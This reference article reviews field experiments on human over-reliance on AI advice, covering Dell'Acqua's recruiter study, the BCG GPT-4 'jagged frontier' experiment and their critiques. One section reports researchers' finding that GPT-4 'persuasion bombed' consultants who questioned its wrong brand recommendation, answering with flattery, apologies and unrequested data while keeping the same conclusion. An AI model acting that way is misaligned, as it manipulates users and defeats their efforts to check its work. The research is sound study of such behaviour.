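# Field experiments on workers "falling asleep at the wheel" with AI

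## Why better AI advice could lead to worse decisions

Workers who "fall asleep at the wheel" put in less effort and follow an AI's advice without checking it, because the AI is usually right. In his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI tools of different quality to see whether the better tools made them less attentive. He and colleagues later gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Both studies are field experiments, meaning randomized trials with real workers, although the researchers designed the tasks.

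A firm that uses AI to screen job applicants can let the AI decide, or it can have the AI advise a person who decides. A good reason to keep a person in charge is that a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that aren't on the CV, much as a truck driver can handle roadworks that are new to an automated system. But the person adds something only by paying attention, which takes effort. If the AI is right nearly all the time, the person has little reason to make that effort. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes the economist Susan Athey as saying that a firm might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention," even where the AI would decide better.

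Workers can over-trust AI advice, following it when their own checking would have given a better answer, or under-trust it, overriding or ignoring advice that was right. Researchers call a settled tendency to under-trust such advice "algorithm aversion". The firm cares about combined accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person has AI advice. This can differ considerably from the accuracy of the AI or the person alone.

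### AI quality and human effort as substitutes

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, and already ask whether people might "fall asleep at the wheel". A worker and an AI both look for a worthwhile project. The AI learns what every project is worth with probability E, which represents the AI's quality. The worker learns this with probability e. Raising e takes effort, and each additional percentage point takes more effort than the last. The worker and the firm may prefer different projects. The worker gets a benefit of b from their own favourite and βb from the firm's, where β is at most 1.

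If the worker has the final say, effort rises until the disutility of one more unit reaches (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has the final say, effort stops sooner, at (1 − E)b. Both thresholds fall as E grows, because the worker's own knowledge matters only when the AI has not already supplied an acceptable answer. A better AI therefore lowers effort in both cases. Athey and colleagues call AI quality and human effort "strategic substitutes", meaning that more of one reduces the return on the other.

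Whether the firm loses depends on how fast effort falls as the AI improves. In a simple case that Athey and colleagues work through, effort costs e²/2, b equals 1, and the worker and the firm want the same thing. Effort is then 1 − E, and the firm's payoff, as a share of the best possible, is 1 − E + E². The payoff is 1 without AI, 0.75 with an AI that finds the answer half the time (E = 0.5), and 1 again only with a perfect AI. This case is extreme because a worker without AI tries hard enough to find the answer every time, which leaves the AI nothing to add.

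In Athey and colleagues' model, a firm always wants the better AI if its interests differ enough from the worker's, or if the worker's effort responds only weakly to AI quality. Otherwise, the firm may do better to keep the AI's quality below what is technically possible, a design they call "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which is biased towards choices the worker dislikes so that the worker stays alert to prevent them.

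### Dell'Acqua's model

Dell'Acqua keeps the person in charge throughout and asks how the combined accuracy of person and AI changes as the AI becomes more precise. A recruiter must decide whether to hire a candidate, who is good with probability p and otherwise bad. The AI sends a signal s between 0 and 1. The signal has density a·s^(a−1) if the candidate is good and a·(1−s)^(a−1) if the candidate is bad.

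The number a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 both densities are flat, so the signal doesn't help tell good candidates from bad ones and the AI is useless. At a = 2 the signals of good candidates lean towards 1 and those of bad candidates towards 0. As a grows without limit, the signals approach 1 for good candidates and 0 for bad ones. An AI that recommended every candidate with a signal above one half would be right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a, which is 75% at a = 2 and 85% at a ≈ 2.74.

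The recruiter sees the signal and updates by Bayes' rule. The probability that the candidate is good becomes

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can now check the candidate or rely on the AI. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. Checking always reveals the truth but subtracts C, a number between 0 and one half, so it yields 1 − C for certain. Without a check, hiring yields P on average and rejecting yields 1 − P. The recruiter therefore checks only when P is between C and 1 − C, rejects without checking when P is lower, and hires without checking when P is higher.

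A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so a decision based on the signal alone is more often right. But it also moves more candidates out of the middle range where checking is worthwhile, and decisions that checking would have made certain are then only probably right. Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that the second effect can outweigh the first, making combined accuracy U-shaped in the AI's precision.

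A recruiter with a useless AI checks every candidate and makes no mistakes, and one with a perfect AI makes none without checking anybody. Anywhere in between, some signals are strong enough that the recruiter doesn't check, yet are sometimes wrong, so accuracy must dip. The proof doesn't show how deep the dip is or where it falls. It also requires p to lie between C and 1 − C, a condition Dell'Acqua doesn't state. If only 5% of candidates are good and C is 0.1, a recruiter with a useless AI rejects everybody without checking and is wrong 5% of the time, so the U-shaped curve starts at 95% accuracy rather than 100%.

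### A worked example

The figures below show the size of the effect when p = 0.5, meaning half the candidates are good. They are this reference's calculations from Dell'Acqua's formulas; he did not publish them. The worker's net payoff is combined accuracy minus the cost of the checks.

| Cost of checking | Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of cases the worker checks | Combined accuracy | Worker's net payoff |
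|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |
| C = 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| C = 0.1 | 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 0.935 |
| C = 0.1 | 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 0.975 |
| C = 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.700 |
| C = 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% | 0.790 |
| C = 0.3 | 85% | 20% | 92.9% | 0.869 |
| C = 0.3 | 95% | 6% | 97.2% | 0.955 |

When checking takes little effort (C = 0.1) and the firm replaces a 75% accurate AI with an 85% accurate one, the worker checks 49% of cases instead of 80%, and combined accuracy falls from 99.0% to about 98.4%. With the weaker AI, a signal of 0.15 means a 15% chance that the candidate is good, so the worker checks. With the stronger AI, the same signal means a chance of just under 5%, so the worker rejects all such candidates without checking, including the few who are good.

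With C = 0.3 the same upgrade helps, and combined accuracy rises from 91.0% to about 92.9%. The curve is still U-shaped, but its lowest point moves from an AI accuracy of about 85% when checking takes little effort to about 75% when it takes a lot. A worker who finds checking laborious already skips most of it with the weaker AI, so there is less effort left to lose and the better advice counts for more. A firm therefore cannot tell from the theorem alone whether the next upgrade will hurt. It would also need to know C, the ratio of the trouble of checking one case to what a correct decision is worth to the worker.

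The losses are also small. At C = 0.1, the upgrade raises wrong decisions from 10 to about 16 per thousand. The losses could never be very large at that value of C, because a worker in this model skips the check only when the chance of error is below C.

The upgrade makes the worker better off, raising the net payoff from 0.91 to 0.935, but it hurts an employer who cares about correct decisions and gets nothing from the effort saved. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same split between worker and institution in a later and more general model. The worker knows exactly how good the AI is, so over-trust, in the sense of following advice that a check would have corrected, can come from a sensible decision to save effort. Per hundred candidates, the upgrade saves about 31 checks and adds about 0.6 of an error. An employer who can put the saved time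 to other use therefore benefits, unless avoiding one error is worth as much as the time spent on about fifty checks.

### What the result rests on

Dell'Acqua's model relies heavily on the assumption that checking always takes the same effort, C, whether the candidate is a near-certain reject or could go either way. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, instead let the effort depend on how much uncertainty the check removes. They prove that AI advice then never lowers decision quality when there are two possible states, as there are here, though it can when there are three or more. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, had already found that machine input always improves overall accuracy in a narrower model of that kind. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the job. Reading a whole CV takes about as long whoever sent it, which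 favours fixed effort, but a recruiter who can stop after one line is closer to the alternative.

The model also assumes that a check always gives the right answer, an assumption Dell'Acqua says he made for simplicity. He argues that if checking improved the decision without perfecting it, the curve would be J-shaped. Accuracy would still dip as the AI improved, but it would end up higher with a perfect AI than with a useless one.

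Perfect checking also explains his second theorem, that algorithm aversion leads to more precise combined decisions. He models aversion as a belief that a is lower than it is. Every signal then looks weaker to the worker, so P seems closer to the middle and the worker checks more often. Since a check is never wrong, extra checking can only improve accuracy. The theorem holds in the model, but it is hard to treat as advice to firms, and Dell'Acqua points out that his set-up rules out an AI more accurate than its user. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who spread limited effort over many projects, and find instead that underestimating the AI slows the gains from better AI.

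Checking can reduce accuracy when the AI is better than its checker. Suppose the AI is still 85% accurate and p = 0.5, but the worker's own judgement is right only 75% of the time and replaces the AI's recommendation whenever the worker checks. By the same kind of calculation, a distrustful worker who checks every candidate gets 75% right, while one who never checks gets 85%. Leaving aside the effort of checking, the most accurate policy is to check only the 26% or so of candidates for whom the AI's confidence is lowest, which gives about 88%.

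So the argument for keeping workers attentive depends on their being able to correct the AI when they check its advice. Evidence from outside the model also suggests this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and according to MIT Sloan, the tasks on which combinations did well included those where people outperform the AI on its own. The recruiters may have been less accurate than the AI. Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that they would have done better by simply following the 85% accurate AI than they did by making decisions with its help.

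## What happened when recruiters were given AI of different quality

To test his model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform and had each judge 44 job applications. He advertised the work as screening for a consultancy with a large client, so it looked like an ordinary job. All the recruiters had at least a year's experience in recruitment, and 89% worked from the United States.

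The recruiters had to decide which applicants for a software engineering job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could score every decision because he had built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a maths test. On screen, recruiters saw each applicant's name and buttons that opened sections of the CV. The software recorded their clicks and the time they spent.

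Recruiters were randomly assigned to four groups of 45 or 46 people. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions included that figure. The 85% AI (the "Good AI" in the paper) was the most accurate of the programs that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study with the same survey data. The 75% AI ("Bad AI") combined two middling programs from that study. The near-perfect AI passed on the right answers instead of making predictions.

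All recruiters judged the first four applications without AI. For the next eight, those who had an AI saw its recommendation. Recruiters learned after each of these 12 decisions whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the last 32, and the results count only those. Recruiters charged their usual rate for one hour, $40.25 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. Excluding them is slightly odd in a study of inattention, but he reports that the 19 were spread evenly across the groups and that the results hold with them included.

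### Accuracy

The table adds the effects that Dell'Acqua estimates, using his basic set of controls, to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% |
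| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% |

The 75% AI increased the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, the 85% AI by 2.1, and the near-perfect AI by 12.5. Neither the gain from the 85% AI nor the one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups (p = 0.52) is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly 4 points in favour of the 75% AI to 2 points in favour of the 85% AI.

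The claim that the worse AI led to better decisions therefore depends on the confidence-weighted score. After each decision, recruiters rated their confidence on a five-step scale. A correct decision scores from 6 (not confident at all) to 10 (extremely confident), and a wrong one from 5 (not confident at all) to 1 (extremely confident). The 75% group scored 0.21 points higher than the 85% group (p = 0.06, or 0.05 once Dell'Acqua also controls for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications). He says he preregistered both measures, meaning he named them publicly before collecting data.

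A higher score can come from more correct decisions or from the confidence ratings. Someone who is "very confident" scores 9 when right and 2 when wrong, so one more correct decision per hundred raises the average by about 0.07. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the 0.21 comes from confidence. The 75% group may have felt surer when they were right and less sure when they were wrong. Or they may have been surer about everything, which raises the score of anyone who is right three times in four. Dell'Acqua doesn't report the confidence ratings separately, so it is hard to know which.

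### Time and effort

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those without it. The gap between the two AI groups would rarely arise by chance alone (p < 0.01). The 75% group also clicked slightly more than the 85% group, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

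The 85% group worked no less than people without AI, and the 75% group worked more. This doesn't quite match the model, in which effort can only fall once people get an AI. If people without AI are the baseline, the 85% group didn't fall asleep at the wheel, and the open question is why the 75% group slowed down. Perhaps they spent the extra time weighing a doubtful recommendation against the CV. They had time to spare, because 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes of a paid hour.

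### Errors caught and good advice overridden

The follow rates give a rough estimate of what the recruiters' own judgement added, though the calculation is this reference's, not Dell'Acqua's. In the 85% group, recruiters overrode the AI in about 26 of every 100 decisions. Each decision was a yes or a no, so every override either corrected an AI error or introduced a new one. Following the AI every time would have given 85 correct decisions, but the group got 74.4, so harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by 10.6. That means about 18 of the 26 overrides were harmful and 8 were helpful.

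| Per 100 decisions | AI right, followed | AI right, overridden | AI wrong, overridden | AI wrong, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate AI | 52 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| 85% accurate AI | 67 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| Over 99% accurate AI (treated as 100%) | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

For every 100 recommendations from the AI that was 85% accurate, recruiters caught about 8 of the 15 errors and overrode about 18 of the 85 correct recommendations. They both over-trusted and under-trusted the AI, and under-trust did more damage. Over-trust accounted for at most the 7 errors they let through, some of which they would have made on their own. Recruiters had some idea of when to step in, since they overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and only about a fifth of the right ones. But right recommendations were so much more common that only about 30% of overrides were correct.

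The row for the 75% AI is not believable. It shows recruiters catching 24 of 25 errors, although similar recruiters get more than a quarter of applications wrong on their own. The problem is probably the 53% follow rate. A recruiter who ignored the AI, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would still agree with it about 61% of the time. Either the recruiters deliberately contradicted the AI and were nearly always right when it was wrong, or the follow rate for this group measures something other than how often they agreed with the AI.

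This casts some doubt on the 85% row too, although the near-perfect group's figures are consistent. With an AI that is always right, accuracy should equal the follow rate, and the two figures are 84.8% and 84.9%. Whatever the follow rate was in the 85% group, its 74.4% accuracy means that recruiters overrode at least 10 or 11 correct recommendations per hundred. Recruiters in the near-perfect group rejected about 15 in every 100 recommendations, despite having been told that the AI was almost never wrong, and ended up about as accurate as the 85% AI would have been on its own.

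### Following the AI, experience and learning

Dell'Acqua also tries to estimate directly whether following the AI more often makes decisions worse. He uses an instrumental-variable regression, which treats random assignment to the 85% AI instead of the 75% AI as a nudge towards following advice. He estimates that going from never following the AI to always following it lowers correct decisions by 4.1 points, but the standard error is 7.8, so the effect could easily be zero. The estimated fall in the confidence-weighted score is 1.08, which is significant only at the 10% level.

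This adds little to the comparison of groups, because dividing the one-point accuracy gap by the 21-point gap in follow rates gives nearly the same answer. The method also requires that the choice of AI affected accuracy only through how often people followed it, which can't be true here because one AI gave better advice than the other.

In the abstract, Dell'Acqua writes that more experienced recruiters drove the effects. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience in recruitment, the 75% AI added 3.1 points and the 85% AI added 1.0. Among the rest, the figures were 0.4 and 2.5. The near-perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less than inexperienced ones (10.9 points against 16.8), which fits his suggestion that experts are more willing to rely on their own judgment. Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before showed a similar pattern. But the less experienced group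 has only 49 people, or about a dozen for each version of the AI. If the groups are treated as independent, none of these differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters reaches twice its standard error. The pattern is worth testing again, but I wouldn't base a hiring policy on it.

According to the abstract, recruiters with the 75% AI also learned to work with it and improved. Dell'Acqua splits the 32 scored decisions into halves, and the 75% group's advantage over people without AI barely changed, from 3.3 points in the first half to 3.1 in the second. The 85% group's advantage rose from 1.9 to 2.5. All groups became a little more accurate, including people without AI, who went from 70.9% to 73.8%. The 75% group's extra time per application did fall, from about 12 seconds to 8, with no loss of accuracy, so they may have learned to work faster. They may also have learned something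 during the 12 practice applications, which these comparisons leave out.

### Collins's critique

The 85% AI would have done better alone, as Collins argues, and even the 75% AI would have roughly matched the recruiters who used it. He concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

Dell'Acqua accepts full delegation when the AI is perfect. For imperfect AI, he points to workers' private information and to applicants' ability to tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm. Both are good reasons to keep a recruiter in a real hiring process, but the experiment removed them. Recruiters had to ignore everything except maths ability, and the applications came from survey data that nobody had tailored. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to better advice, but not that an employer gains from keeping them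 attentive, because the employer here would have gained most by leaving the recruiters out.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the AIs differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. He suspects that the percentages had no effect but that some of the words might have. The practice round can't have helped recruiters much in judging the AI's accuracy, since over eight applications a 75% accurate AI gets 6 right on average and an 85% accurate one gets 6.8. If the wording caused the difference in effort, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

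His last objection is that a weak treatment and a p-value close to 0.05 are classic signs of a result that won't replicate. He expects the accuracy difference to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. The statistical evidence is indeed stronger for the time difference. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that fewer than a tenth of the papers he has read in the wider field have openly available data. Dell'Acqua preregistered his study, but the 2022 paper lists the preregistration as embargoed, and Collins couldn't check it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no newer version of the paper, no public dataset and no direct replication.

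### Similar experiments

The closest later test used a different task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid about 3,500 people in the United States to judge whether statements were true, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. Seeing the estimate reduced effort by roughly a tenth but raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The researchers also measured accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence, and found that effort fell too little for less precise advice to be better.

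Participants in this experiment also trusted the AI too little. They would have done better to copy it when it was confident, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute their failure to do so mostly to people overrating their own information. They contrast the modest fall in effort in their experiment with a fall of nearly 40% in the recruiter study. That figure matches the difference in time spent between the 85% and 75% groups. The fall is about 7%, and indistinguishable from zero, when the comparison is with recruiters who had no AI, which is the kind of comparison Agarwal and colleagues made in their own experiment.

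In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), final accuracy also tended to rise with AI quality, though weakly. Neither experiment used recruiters or repeated Dell'Acqua's design, so they don't refute his finding, but they make it less likely that better AI generally leads to worse decisions.

### How others have retold the study

Many readers know the experiment from Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the later BCG study. In *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, adapted from the 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all." The comparison with no AI is wrong. The 85% group scored slightly higher than people without AI on both measures of accuracy, although neither difference is statistically significant.

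Mollick also says that these recruiters became lazy and less skilled in their own judgement, and did not improve over time. In the experiment, they spent about as long on each application as people without AI, and their accuracy rose between the two halves of the task. Nobody measured their skill afterwards, because they judged only the first four applications without AI.

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published by Harvard Business School's AI institute in April 2026, returns to the study but still cites the 2022 working paper. It calls the results "clear and striking" and says the 75% group outperformed the 85% group, without mentioning that there was no detectable difference between the two in correct decisions. It also repeats the claim about learning. It draws a more careful lesson for executives, that combined performance "might not move in lockstep with AI accuracy improvements."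 The experiment supports this lesson, since the better AI was ten points more accurate but the confidence interval extends to a gain of only about two points in the decisions people made with it.

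## What happened when consultants used GPT-4 on two kinds of task

In Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, the AI gave only a yes or a no on each applicant, and he told the recruiters how accurate it was. In 2023 he and eight colleagues ran an experiment at BCG with GPT-4, which could write a whole report but whose accuracy on a given task was hard to know in advance. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Organization Science* in March of that year, under the title *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

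The "jagged technological frontier" separates tasks that people do better with AI, which are inside the frontier, from those they do worse with it, which are outside. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on different sides. The frontier differs between models and changes over time, so a new release can bring a task inside.

### How the experiment worked

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants, and most were early in their careers. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to develop a new shoe, a task meant to be within GPT-4's capabilities. The other 373 analysed a clothing company's brands, a task meant to exceed those capabilities.

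Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short training in prompting, with videos and documents. The tool worked like ChatGPT and used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Of the consultants who had it, 97.6% used it at least once.

BCG counted honest participation towards annual bonuses, withheld that credit from the bottom 5%, and told supervisors about the top 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the study a "laboratory-in-the-field" experiment, but the tasks were realistic. BCG uses versions of some of them to screen job applicants.

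### The shoe task

The shoe task had 18 parts and a 90-minute limit. Consultants listed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, picked one, described a prototype and named it. They then divided the footwear market into segments, wrote slogans, planned a focus group, and drafted a memo and press copy. The last part was an outline for a 2,500-word article about the process. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts of this kind.

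| Shoe task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality, graded by MBA students (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Quality, graded by design experts (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Creativity of single ideas, graded by design experts (1 to 10) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

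Nobody could leave early, so the researchers timed how long people took to reach the last part. Consultants with GPT-4 alone got there 28% sooner than those without AI, and those who also received the training got there 22% sooner. People without AI needed 84 of the 90 minutes, so the time limit probably explains much of the gap in completion.

Three MBA students graded each answer without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the average grade by 30%, and by 34% with training. These percentages are a little arbitrary because the grading scale starts at 1. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would have a higher average grade than a randomly chosen consultant without AI about 93% of the time, or 98% after training.

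These gains are smaller than the one that first made the study known. The September 2023 working paper of the same title, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), reported "more than 40% higher quality", based on gains of 38% without training and 42.5% with it. The working paper used two human graders per answer, drawn from BCG and from MBA students, while the journal article used three, all MBA students. The estimated effects on grades given by GPT-4 are the same in both versions, so the consultants' answers evidently didn't change. The 2026 abstract no longer gives a percentage for quality.

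The article also includes a check on whether business students were simply impressed by fluent AI prose. Design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 parts and found even larger gains of 36% and 39%. When they rated single shoe ideas for creativity alone, the gains were only 12% and 14%. GPT-4 may have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them. In the working paper, ideas from consultants with GPT-4 also resembled one another more than ideas from consultants without it.

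Weaker consultants appeared to gain more. In *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), Harvard Business School reports an improvement of 31% for consultants in the lower half on the first task and 11% for those in the upper half. The working paper's figures were 43% and 17%.

But these figures compare AI users' grades on the shoe task with their own earlier grades on a task about a new drink. People who do badly on one short test tend to do better on the next, because some of them were unlucky the first time, and people who do well tend to do worse. This would give the lower half a larger gain even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally. The effect could be large here, since an extra point on the drink task was associated with less than 0.2 of an extra point on the shoe task. A fair test would compare each half with consultants of similar skill who had no AI.

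### The brand case

The other consultants advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with brands for men, women and children. They had up to 60 minutes to write a note of 500 to 750 words on which brand to invest in for revenue growth, and how to improve that brand. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and a set of notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the conclusion, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed. The researchers adapted the case so that GPT-4 would answer incorrectly if someone gave it only the instructions, the data and the interviews.

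| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The share of correct answers fell by 13.9 percentage points with GPT-4 and by 24.5 points with GPT-4 and training. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 24 points and 14 to 35 points, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance, but the size of each is uncertain.

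According to the journal article's abstract, consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to produce a correct solution. That figure is the average fall in percentage points, from 84.5% correct answers without AI to about 65% with it. In relative terms, consultants with AI were about 23% less likely to be right and more than twice as likely to be wrong, since wrong answers rose from 15.5% to about 35%.

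Consultants with GPT-4 finished 18% faster than those without AI, and those who also had training finished 30% faster. BCG consultants and business students who didn't know the correct brand also found the notes written with GPT-4 more persuasive, giving them higher marks for how clear and well supported their arguments were.

Without AI, notes that recommended the wrong brand averaged 5.3 and those that recommended the right one averaged 6.0. GPT-4 raised the average even for wrong notes by roughly one and a half points, to about 7. A manager who judged the notes by how well they were argued would therefore have preferred a typical wrong note written with GPT-4 to a typical right one written without it.

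### Was this over-trust?

Some of these consultants over-trusted GPT-4. The groups were comparable, and 84.5% of consultants without AI found the right brand, compared with about 65% of those with GPT-4. So at least 19 or so of every 100 consultants with GPT-4 gave a wrong answer but would have given the right one alone. Still, most consultants with GPT-4 got it right, even though the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail.

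A firm can't use the size of the fall to predict how much harm to expect in ordinary work, because the experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers had pretested it to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle. They wrote in 2023 that such a task was difficult to design, because the AI was "surprisingly capable". The preregistration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. Two tasks are enough to show that GPT-4 helps with some work and harms other work, but not to show how jagged the boundary is or how often consultants cross it.

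It is harder to tell whether the consultants fell asleep at the wheel than whether the recruiters did, because the recruiters had AIs of different quality, while all the consultants with AI had the same GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that losses like these can arise when an AI performs exceptionally well on neighbouring tasks. That is plausible, but nobody in the brand case had just seen GPT-4 do well on the shoe task. A direct test would have the same people do both tasks, in different orders.

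The time savings are consistent with lower effort, especially as BCG doesn't consider time spent when it evaluates performance. But GPT-4 can draft a 700-word note in moments, so a consultant who checked everything carefully could still have finished early. Consultants also worked faster on the shoe task, where their answers improved. Without a record of how long people spent reading the interviews, the total time doesn't show whether they worked carelessly, wrote faster with GPT-4, or read carefully and were then persuaded by its wrong argument.

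Copying is a more direct sign of reliance, but in the working paper the researchers measured it only on the shoe task. They compared each answer with the closest reply from GPT-4, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (an exact copy). Consultants most often averaged about 0.87, which amounts to changing a few words. Copying was more common after training, and answers that copied more got better grades. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn against assuming that people who copied had given up their own judgement, since some may have improved the reply through repeated prompting before pasting it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that consultants who did worse with AI tended to adopt its output blindly, and cite this measure as evidence. The measure can't support that claim, because the consultants who did worse were working on the brand case.

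Training in prompting slightly improved grades on the shoe task, but the trained group did worst on the brand case, so perhaps learning to prompt made people trust GPT-4 too much. However, the 10.6-point gap between the trained and untrained GPT-4 groups on the brand case is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in the trained group's favour to 23 points against it. The evidence that training caused more errors is therefore weak, though there is stronger evidence that trained consultants spent less time.

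### How GPT-4 replied when consultants questioned it

A follow-up study suggests that some consultants checked GPT-4's advice but were persuaded to drop their doubts. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the BCG experiment, analysed logs from the brand case in a 2025 working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, which is everyone who had GPT-4 for that case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 consultants tried to validate its output, for example by asking it to justify a claim or pointing out an inconsistency. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

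The researchers describe a pattern they call "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 tended to repeat its recommendation with more statistics when a consultant first questioned it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, along with more claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. GPT-4 also flooded users with data and analysis they hadn't asked for, according to a summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review.

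If this is why consultants went wrong, telling them to pay more attention would not be enough. They would need to check GPT-4's advice against something other than GPT-4. Walsh reports that the researchers suggest, among other things, checking facts outside the chat and using a separate AI system to criticize the first one's output.

Persuasion, inattention or both could explain the errors. About 85 of the 244 consultants chose the wrong brand, roughly 47 more than expected from the error rate without AI. Those extra errors could all have come from the 72 who questioned GPT-4, or all from the other 172. The 172 were not necessarily inattentive, because a consultant could have checked the advice by rereading the interviews without typing anything.

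The study also cannot show whether the rhetoric changed anyone's mind, because all the consultants used the same GPT-4 and none had a version that readily admitted mistakes. Those who questioned it chose to, and may have differed from the rest in skill or suspicion. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, nevertheless told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one business case and one model, particularly when most consultants with GPT-4 got the case right.

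Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used an old model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The first objection is fair, but the second is less convincing because 84.5% of consultants without AI chose the same brand out of three. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but it suggests that the evidence in the case favours that brand.

### Newer models are still uneven

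AI has improved greatly since April 2023. Newer models have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest and helped to produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The best of them can very probably solve the brand case, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to which tasks are outside the frontier today. People may still react to a wrong but persuasive answer in much the same way.

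Much stronger models can also fail at simple things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly, but on average they got every variant right on every repeated try in only 86% of groups. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

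Like the brand case, these questions don't measure how common failures are in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. They also tested models alone, whereas the BCG frontier concerns people working with AI. A model can fail at a task without making its user's work worse. For example, someone who can see the picture would notice a wrong count of coffee mugs at a glance.

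The inconsistency is more worrying when mistakes are harder to spot. A consultant might try a model on one brand case, get the right answer, and then trust it on a similar case where it fails.

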